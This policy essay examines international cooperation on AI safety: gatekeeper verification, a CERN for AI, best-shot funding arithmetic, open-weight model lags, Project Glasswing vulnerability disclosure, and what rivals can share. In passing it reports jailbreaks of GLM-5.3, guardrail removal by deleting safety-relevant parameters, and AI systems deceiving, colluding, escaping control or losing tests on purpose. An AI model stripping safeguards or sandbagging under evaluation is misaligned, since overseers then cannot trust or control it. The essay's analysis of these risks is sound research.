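The most ambitious public attempt to go further has changed course. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed its *Safeguarded AI* programme with £59 million. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, was that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" with mathematical safety guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. That limit would be only as reliable as the mathematical model of the world used to calculate it. Engineers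 can probably model an electricity grid well enough for this, but a general-purpose assistant may affect almost anything.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the Safeguarded AI programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI. Frontier models were improving so quickly that the programme's director, David Dalrymple, expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs, and made cybersecurity the first application. By May 2026, Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

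Verification also has a theoretical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour above a certain level of complexity. This limit makes the AI less useful but not less safe, because a gatekeeper can refuse any action it can't certify. The paper favours requiring each action to come with its own proof.

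Making proofs easier to produce has therefore brought secure containers for AI much closer, but verified AI behaviour only a little closer. Secure containers would still be very useful, and any developer could copy them.

### A CERN for AI safety

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international AI Safety Project before governments had funded much of this work. The project would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power, engineers and, through agreements with developers, access to advanced models. The British and American governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably have to start it, and other countries would join later. The project would publish its safety findings, but members could own or cheaply license any commercially valuable inventions.

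Ho and colleagues identified two main difficulties. The project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most dangerous systems, where they may be most useful, though joint appointments could reduce that problem. Companies might also refuse access to their models, since a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. However, outsiders can develop tests without seeing a model's weights, and researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights but may not need the newest model.

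Their models were CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. Chatham House, a London think tank, credits CERN's great scientific success to its founding convention, which provides for direct government funding and gives the laboratory legal privileges that protect it from political pressure. Even so, CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, was late. Member states approved it in 1994 and planned to finish it in 2005, but it started in September 2008, broke down nine days later and did not restart until November 2009. It cost more than 4 billion Swiss francs. In 2012 physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, which had been their main goal for it.

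ITER has done much worse. When its seven members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to spend about 5 billion euros on construction and to start the reactor in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and added about 5 billion euros to a bill that had already reached roughly 20 billion. Part of the trouble is a weakest-link problem within this best-shot project. Members make components at home and ship them to France, so one faulty or late component can delay the whole reactor.

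An AI safety research team can start on rented computers, without needing anything like a 27-kilometre tunnel. But an 18-year delay would be far more damaging in AI safety, because leading models go out of date within a year or so.

The phrase "CERN for AI" also has several meanings. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, traces the idea to a 2017 talk by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. Some would test models, some would give Europe more computing power, and others would build frontier models jointly. *Building CERN for AI*, one of the more detailed plans, comes from the Centre for Future Generations and would begin with European countries and close partners, then admit others in tiers. Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the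 incentives of companies and countries (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*).

Governments have so far built something much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with money from governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded grants to 60 projects. The whole fund is about a tenth of DART's cost. AISI had promised another round that summer, but its *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

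### One project or several

The Alignment Project spreads its money over 60 attempts, while a CERN for AI safety would put most of its money into one place. Splitting the money is better if the attempts are independent. If five independent projects each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). If the same possible flaw decides the outcome of all five, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is still only 20%.

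Real projects probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose all five rest on an assumption that has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has an independent 50% chance of success, and otherwise they all fail. Each project still has a 20% chance overall.

| Research programme | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One project | 20% |
| Five projects that share a decisive flaw | 20% |
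| Five projects that share an uncertain assumption | 39% |
| Those five, plus a sixth that shares the assumption | 39% |
| Those five, plus a sixth, independent project with a 20% chance | 51% |
| Five independent projects | 67% |

A single large project is the better choice only if pooling the money raises its chance of success enough. It would need a chance above 67% to beat five independent small projects, but only above 39% to beat five that share the uncertain assumption. Some experiments are also too expensive for a small team, so a small project that needs one might have no chance of success.

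These figures assume that people can recognise a success. If one of five methods works but nobody can tell which, a developer that picks at random has a one in five chance of choosing the right one. Research on how to evaluate safety methods therefore makes every other project more valuable.

### Seven techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far the leading methods share their weaknesses. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend with seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

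- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear its cost.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be well behaved.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

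| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue, and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
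| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then uses the results to train a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques in the table need the fewest resources, but all three could fail under the same five conditions, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only weakness they clearly share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Nobody yet knows whether the two would work well together in a frontier model.

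Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They based the counts on argument rather than experiments, and a technique with one likely weakness may be worse than a technique with five unlikely ones. They also judge the last two techniques more harshly in the text than in the table. For example, they warn that models trained by iterated amplification might collude or deceive people.

If every developer adopts the same method, they all share its weaknesses, which is not always bad. Suppose ten developers each use a method that has a 10% chance of a hidden fault. If they share one method, there is a 10% chance that all ten fail at once. If they use ten unrelated methods, there is a 65% chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all of them do. A common method is safer if a single failure would ruin everyone, while variety is safer if the developers whose methods work could contain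 the damage.

Developers could each do better by using two methods with unrelated faults. If either method alone were enough to prevent a disaster, protection would fail only if both were faulty, and the chance of that would be 1% even if every developer used the same pair. A best-shot strategy should therefore include a search for a second breakthrough with different weaknesses, even after the first appears to have worked.

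### Who pays and who goes first

Under the best-shot rule, when two countries could each fund the research, each may wait for the other to pay. CERN avoids this by charging its members roughly in proportion to national income. Waiting also saves very little in AI safety, because the sums are small. A rich country that delays a 100-million-dollar programme in the hope that a rival will fund it saves at most that amount, and it faces greater danger in the meantime.

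Blomquist and colleagues worry that companies will invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to give away the results. Governments could promise in advance to pay for a successful method, as they have done for vaccines, but they would have to define success precisely enough to put it in a contract. Formal verification involves the same difficulty.

The country that goes first may not be the most suitable provider, as when B provided safety instead of A in the three-country example. A joint laboratory could also be a poor provider. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that, without a pause in AI development, a new public laboratory would run two or three generations behind the leading companies. That would be a serious handicap for a laboratory that built its own models, but a smaller one for the project Ho and colleagues proposed, which would study the companies' models.

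The strict formula also understates the value of modest early contributions, which are rarely wasted because scientists can build on other teams' published work. Some repetition is useful, since an independent team can catch a mistake before every developer copies it, but a fifth or sixth project that makes the same assumption as the others is wasteful. A public list of funded projects, with the main assumption behind each, would help funders avoid such duplication.

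### A method that nobody uses

Developers may know how to make a system safer and still decide not to. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, which is often performance. Their extreme example is a proposal to build no AI systems more capable than those of 2010. Such systems would be very safe, but hardly any developer would accept the proposal.

Developers adopted human feedback because it improved their products. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI, by contrast, to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that adopted it alone would lose customers. Formal verification can also slow development. Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon's cloud business whose automated proofs became fragile as the code grew, delaying the release of new versions.

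Dung and Mai argue that publicly funded projects are better placed to develop expensive methods because they don't have to keep up with competitors. One of the Alignment Project's grants went to LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI. But if the safer system is still less capable, developers who use it will be at a disadvantage even if public money paid for the research. Governments would then have to subsidise the system or require every frontier developer to use it, and the second option is a weakest-link policy.

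Researchers can also try to lower the tax. A method that removes 90% of the risk with almost no downside for developers might prevent more harm than one that removes 99% but makes models half as useful, because many more developers would adopt it. Funders should therefore judge a proposal partly by how much of a burden the method would be for developers.

### If there is nothing to find

Resources are wasted if nobody can find the breakthrough. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question "Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely?" by saying that nobody has the technical ability to do it. They argue that a group of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can, even if they all agree on a plan.

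Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about the pressure on a joint institute. Its director might have to refuse thousands of research proposals over several decades, while scientists promised a cure for cancer if the rules were relaxed a little. They point out that both the Chernobyl test and the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger went ahead after three earlier attempts or delays, and they suspect that officials would find a fourth delay too embarrassing. Two disasters are weak evidence for such a rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit to being less sure about institutions than about AI.

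Turning lead into gold is possible, but the alchemists didn't know the nuclear physics it requires. Physicists at CERN have since done it, although they made only about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the problem of safe AI is insoluble. They want people to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, and suggest first finding ways to make adults more intelligent. They are also betting on a breakthrough, but would combine that bet with a worldwide ban to allow enough time.

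Their argument is strongest against a joint effort to build AI systems much more intelligent than people. It is weaker against research on secure containers, better tests or more robust models, where partial success is useful and some methods already work. The division of money between research and precautions also matters. If each of five independent projects has only a 1% chance of success, together they have about a 5% chance. That could still be worth paying for when the stakes are so high, but it would be reckless to relax precautions because we expect one of the projects to succeed.

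## Can one careful developer protect against a careless one?

A safety breakthrough would be worth far more if the developer that made it could also protect people from developers that ignored it. The case for guardrails in every country assumes that no developer can do this. Where a safer and stronger system can prevent or contain the harm, the best-shot model describes the risk better than the weakest-link model. Whether a system can do this probably varies between hacked software, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape human control.

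### Bad apples and good apples

Ohl (2021), in *International cooperation as a tool to reduce two existential risks*, classified protection against uncontrolled AI as a weakest-link good. Ohl argued that a single unsafe system would likely defeat the protection, because it might shut down all its rivals.

Three years later, a commenter took the opposite view in an online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024). The paper asks whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The commenter compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn of safe and unsafe systems, and argued that the world should make few draws and inspect each one carefully, because an unsafe draw does more harm than a safe draw does good. If one developer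 built a safe system and another built an unsafe one three months later, the commenter thought, the head start wouldn't help much.

The commenter's main reason was that destroying is easier than protecting. People are easy to kill and can't be brought back, and an attacker who could credibly threaten a few powerful people might not need to kill anyone. Most of the defences the commenter expected to work, such as a worldwide ban or control over who may use large computers, would themselves put AI development under central control.

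Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe, and was more worried about a single misaligned system with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson suggested that "one good apple saves the bunch" was just as plausible. A single responsible developer could share a method that makes advanced AI safe, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power, or show that safe practices are commercially viable. The commenter estimated that these achievements, if somebody managed them, would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

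Most of Davidson's examples depend on other developers being willing to learn. A published method doesn't make a developer safer if it refuses to use it, and evidence of danger restrains such a developer only if a government acts on it. The weakest-link argument fails only if a careful developer can protect people without the careless one's cooperation. Davidson thought careful developers would win by a large margin for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI systems could design weapons capable of ending the world. The commenter still disagreed, but the discussion left them more hopeful about the value of experimental evidence.

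### If the first developer settles everything

Ohl also argued that if the first AGI is unsafe, other projects will probably not matter. This is a different rule from the weakest link, because it gives the decision to the fastest developer, who may or may not be the most careless. If pᵢ is the chance that developer i is first and sᵢ is the chance that its system is safe, the chance of a good outcome is:

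p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Suppose developers A, B and C have a 90%, 70% and 40% chance of building a safe system, independently of one another, and each is equally likely to be first.

| What decides the outcome | Chance of a good outcome | If C improves from 40% to 70% | If A improves from 90% to 100% | If C drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe system ruins everyone | 25% | 44% | 28% | 63% |
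| One safe system protects everyone | 98% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| The first system settles it | 67% | 77% | 70% | 80% |

If the first system determines the outcome, a safety improvement by any developer matters in proportion to that developer's chance of being first, so safety behaves like a weighted sum. If A had an 80% chance of being first and the others 10% each, the chance of a good outcome would be 83%, compared with 48% if C had the 80% chance instead. A government that expected the first system to be decisive would therefore care most about the leading developer's safety and about keeping careless developers out of the lead.

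Davidson compared five projects, two of which have learned how to make AI safe, with a single project that has a 40% chance of learning how. Davidson preferred the five projects, which is correct if one safe system can protect everyone, since two of the five have a safe system. But if one unsafe system is enough to cause disaster, the five projects are certain to fail, and the single project's 40% chance is much better. If the first system built determines the outcome and all five projects are equally fast, the two arrangements are equally good.

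### How long a leader stays ahead

A careful leader can prepare other people's defences only while it is ahead. The best available measurements of such a lead compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

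The lag looked longer in cybersecurity, where a head start is especially useful to defenders. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In summer 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported a shorter lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

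Raschka's estimate of three months and Barry's of six to seven months are compatible, because Raschka measured general ability and Barry measured hacking. On either estimate, defenders have less than a year. The cybersecurity lag may have shrunk since Barry's estimate, which predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

The true lead could be longer because, as Raschka points out, developers may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. It could also be much shorter, because a careless developer might be a company with its own closed model, only weeks behind the leader or already ahead. A thief who copied the leader's model would eliminate the lead immediately. None of these measurements show that the leader is careful.

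Open-weight models that catch up with the frontier often have weak guardrails. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they have an interest in that comparison. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from SaferAI, a nonprofit. GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks SaferAI set it.

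### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

If software defenders and attackers have equally capable AI, the defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. But an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed.

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each flaw that remains in a program. The attacker needs to find one flaw to break in, or one in each layer if the program has two layers of protection.

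| Flaws left in each layer | Chance of a break-in, one layer | Chance of a break-in, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 94% |
| 3 | 66% | 43% |
| 1 | 30% | 9% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the program began with 100 flaws in each layer, removing the first 90 would hardly help, because most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs. A leader that finds most of the flaws in the world's software may therefore provide only a small share of the possible protection, unless engineers also build in extra layers.

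Anthropic has made the largest public attempt at this kind of protection. In April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, so they could fix important software before others had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

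Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such projects, who had patched 75. Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out those still unpatched. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Openwall (2026), a security site, noted at the time that Anthropic's dashboard listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity.

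The figures from later in the year are harder to interpret. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public ledger in early November, only 15 more fixes than two months before. At the end of the month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches and 5,087 flaws across 680 projects. The ledger's total appears to include unconfirmed flaws, and VulnCheck's records suggest that some fixes are missing from the ledger. Even on the more favourable count, about seven in eight flaws had no confirmed patch.

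VulnCheck, a security company, also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit Anthropic with finding. That is good evidence against the most alarming predictions, though it can't show whether the flaws were unimportant or were fixed in time. For most of the period, few attackers had a model comparable to Mythos Preview.

### Getting repairs to the people who need them

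A published patch can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this using GLM-5.3 and fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built webpages that could read a file from a visitor's computer if the visitor simply opened the page. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

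Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox experiments. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed despite a budget of about $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not say whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

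Companies that don't publish their code have only limited protection from this. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the core of Windows, without access to the source code, and it produced eight complete attacks. The longest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Organisations often need longer than that to install a patch, because they have to check that it won't crash their systems and may have to shut those systems down first. Digital Today reports that real attackers have already exploited one newly disclosed flaw within 20 hours and another in under 10.

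The software industry usually gave maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, which would have used up all but three days of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the period to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. VulnCheck's figures also show this overlap, as the number of findings marked as duplicates on the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. But a shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more staff, and Anthropic accepts that some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, will take longer.

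A leading developer protects people only if it can find a flaw, somebody can repair it and users can install the repair before attackers can exploit the flaw. Early access to a powerful model mainly speeds up finding flaws. Since repairs and installation now take most of the time, the developer could probably provide more protection by paying for engineers and testing than by finding another thousand flaws.

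### When the protector is the danger

A leader can protect others without having much power over them. For example, a software patch benefits everyone who uses the program, including people in rival countries, and none of them has to obey the company that found the flaw. Stopping a dangerous project against its developer's will takes much more power. A company or state that can shut down any unsafe AI project in the world can probably also shut down safe ones, and much else that it dislikes.

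Suppose careless developers create a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a powerful protector could reduce this to 2%. The protector would make the world less safe if there were more than about an 18% chance that it would abuse its power or lose control of its own system. This calculation assumes that a permanent dictatorship is as bad as any other catastrophe, which people may reasonably dispute.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* tentatively opposes a single project, mainly out of concern about concentration of power, but with great uncertainty. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI risk, describes two related dangers of central control. A government could use AI to make authoritarian rule much harder to resist, or a small group could entrench its own values, including its mistakes, for a very long time.

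Several careful leaders could keep one another in check, but each would be another target for thieves. The commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's post imagined a thief with a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects and a 33% chance against each, the chance of at least one theft would be 70%. A single project might attract more determined thieves, however, since a rival state could take the project as a sign that its opponent wanted to dominate.

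Even limited protection gives a leading developer some power to choose whom it helps. Anthropic picked the partners for Project Glasswing and planned to add more with help from the American and allied governments. Repairs to shared software reach everyone, but a hospital in a country outside that group would get no help with its own systems. A public body with members from rival countries could choose more fairly, though it would need access to the leading developer's model.

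### Software, pathogens and uncontrolled systems

In software, a careful leader can do a lot to protect against a careless developer. Breaking into one company usually leaves others unharmed, so defenders can learn from the attack and repair the flaw elsewhere. Even imperfect protection is therefore worthwhile. But organisations that can't install repairs remain exposed, and an attack on a widely used program could still do enormous damage. Uren (2026) reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking models away from malicious users. On that view, preparing defences is more realistic than controlling access.

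An engineered pathogen is much closer to the weakest-link case, because one release could be enough. If cases doubled every three days, 100 infections would become a million in 40 days. A careful developer's AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of others. Ohl allowed for one exception, a large improvement in defences such as home tests that could detect any virus. Those defences would have to exist before the attack.

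Whether a careful developer can protect against an AI system outside human control depends mostly on how capable that system is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did damage that people could find and repair, so an escape is not necessarily a catastrophe. A much more capable system might copy itself widely, hide, or disable its opponents before anyone understood what was happening. A stronger system under human control could perhaps detect and stop it, if the stronger system was trustworthy. AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that the most dangerous period may come after people learn how to build very powerful AI but before they learn how to build it safely. During that period, developers would have no safe system powerful enough to rely on for protection.

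### Evidence that would settle the argument

Each kind of risk needs its own test.

| Risk | Evidence that a careful leader can protect others | Evidence that everyone needs guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Most users install repairs before open-weight models can exploit the flaws, and serious break-ins become rarer | Attackers routinely strike before repairs arrive, and the number of known but unrepaired flaws keeps growing |
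| Engineered pathogens | In realistic drills, health services detect an unfamiliar disease and contain it with tests, protective equipment and treatments they already have | Even well-prepared countries lose control in the drills before new treatments are ready |
| Uncontrolled AI | In sealed test environments, trusted systems reliably catch untrusted systems of equal ability | Untrusted systems often win, or gain dangerous new abilities faster than defenders can respond |

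Researchers could gather the evidence on software within a year by repeating the Firefox experiment on every major browser and operating system each time a stronger open-weight model came out. They could then compare how long the model took with how long most users took to install the repair. If defenders were consistently faster, the good-apple view would be right about that software, at least until the next model.

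It would be irresponsible to wait for real events to settle the other two cases. Drills for a pandemic are fairly informative because organisers can keep the details secret and measure how long each step takes. Contests between AI systems are less reliable. An untrusted system that recognised the test might lose on purpose, so a defeat for the defenders would be stronger evidence than a victory.

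## Can rival states share safety research without sharing capabilities?

A careful developer's warnings, safeguards and discoveries can protect other countries only if those countries receive them. All three models assume that they do. But a government may withhold them for fear of making a rival's AI more powerful. Some safety work carries little of that risk, but some would almost certainly be useful to a rival.

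Researchers in rival countries already share a lot of research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries, including on AI safety. Cooperation has also spread capabilities. For example, in 2015 a team at Microsoft's research lab in China introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly improved AI systems everywhere.

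### One discovery, several uses

Safety-capability entanglement means that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, or requires capable systems. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". One of their examples is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

Suppose researchers find an internal pattern that appears whenever an AI agent has lost track of its task and is about to invent a result. A paper describing the pattern would let supervisors use it as an alarm and pause the agent. It would also let developers find the points where the agent gets lost and train it on similar problems. The alarm would make the agent easier to oversee, but the training would help it finish longer tasks, which might include hacking.

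Interpretability can also help people remove guardrails. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an earlier finding that deleting about 3% of a model's parameters, chosen for their importance to safety, compromised its safeguards but left it about as useful as before. Knowing where a safeguard is can help engineers strengthen it, but can also let an attacker with a copy of the model remove it.

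Other safety work needs a capable model from the start. Scalable oversight, for example, helps people supervise AI systems whose work they can't check unaided, often by having another AI do some of the checking. A country without a strong model might get little from the method, and giving it the model would share the capability.

Blomquist and colleagues think developers can clearly separate some safety work from capabilities:

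- tools that detect harmful content or discriminatory patterns
- protocols and frameworks for testing safety
- organisational measures, such as plans for responding to incidents
- transparency tools for auditing and explaining what a system does
- basic safety features, such as shutdown mechanisms and access controls

They consider other work tightly coupled to capabilities:

- alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI
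- evaluations that require sophisticated reasoning by an AI
- improvements in reliability that also improve performance
- scalable oversight methods that may advance general capabilities

Evaluation appears in both lists. Interpretability is also hard to place, because Blomquist and colleagues use it to illustrate the paradox but later name interpretability tools among the work that developers could credibly separate. Both can be true, since an inspector could use the alarm in the example without learning how to train a better agent. Whole fields are therefore too broad to approve or forbid, and governments will have to judge particular projects, and sometimes parts of projects.

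### What a rival could gain

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the leader.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

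They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
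| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms are well suited to sharing between rivals because they check a claim about a system without improving the system. For instance, two governments could develop a way to confirm how much computing power a developer had used in training without either learning how to train a better model. Governments can also agree beforehand on what an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own.

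Verifying compliance still carries some risk. An inspector in a data centre might notice how the owner protects it, and a state that helped design the verification tool could build in a way to fake its own compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

Protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly record what everyone already knows. States and companies sometimes bend international standards to suit themselves, but nobody needs access to a rival's models to write one. Protocols are also less valuable because recording existing knowledge doesn't solve open problems. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, so a government can't use their ratings alone to decide which area is most worth pursuing.

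Evaluations are harder to share safely, because good testers try to get the best performance they can from a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon also needs questions from people who know how to make one. Sharing infrastructure, such as a computing cluster, is risky because a rival could use it for something else.

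These ratings are based on argument, and some of the authors' colleagues are more optimistic about evaluations. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They thought competitors could safely cooperate on certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. They also wanted companies and governments to consider sharing their thresholds for unacceptable risk.

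The first two areas match the conclusions of Bucknall and colleagues, but this is not independent confirmation, because Bucknall was a contributor and the participants drew on the earlier paper. The disagreement over evaluations is smaller than it looks. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing tests for false or biased content. Tests of hacking and biological skills, which the Singapore participants also ranked among their priorities, are harder to share safely. For these, rivals could agree on how to report results and what level should cause alarm, while each kept its own test questions secret.

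### Safety scores and general ability

If safety and capability always rose together, it would be hard to share one without the other. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to measure this connection. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common sense, into a single capabilities score. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0% would mean that they had no tendency to agree.

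*the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a post by Ren and colleagues, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capabilities. Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had high correlations with general ability, at 78.7% and 62.1%. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a company trains a more capable model and advertises the result as progress on safety.

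Those results came from 2024 models, and both benchmarks reward helpful answers, which more capable models naturally give. Later results are more mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark asked models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. Under the usual scoring method, models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a standard knowledge test. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the researchers counted only how often a model recognised harmless records as harmless. Under the usual method, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would also have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

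More knowledgeable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, found almost no connection between safety and general ability, with a correlation of about 0.10. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that some safety properties improve as models grow, some get worse, and many stay flat or give mixed results.

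Safer models aren't necessarily more capable, and correlations between safety and capability scores don't settle what a government can share. Newer models may be both safer and more capable because their developers worked harder on both. Even if greater capability does improve a safety score, a safety method need not improve capability. A test whose scores correlate weakly with capability could still be dangerous to share, because its questions could contain instructions for a weapon.

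### Secret weaknesses in shared cryptography

A discovery in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic published two such discoveries in July 2026. Its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither attack affected any system in use.

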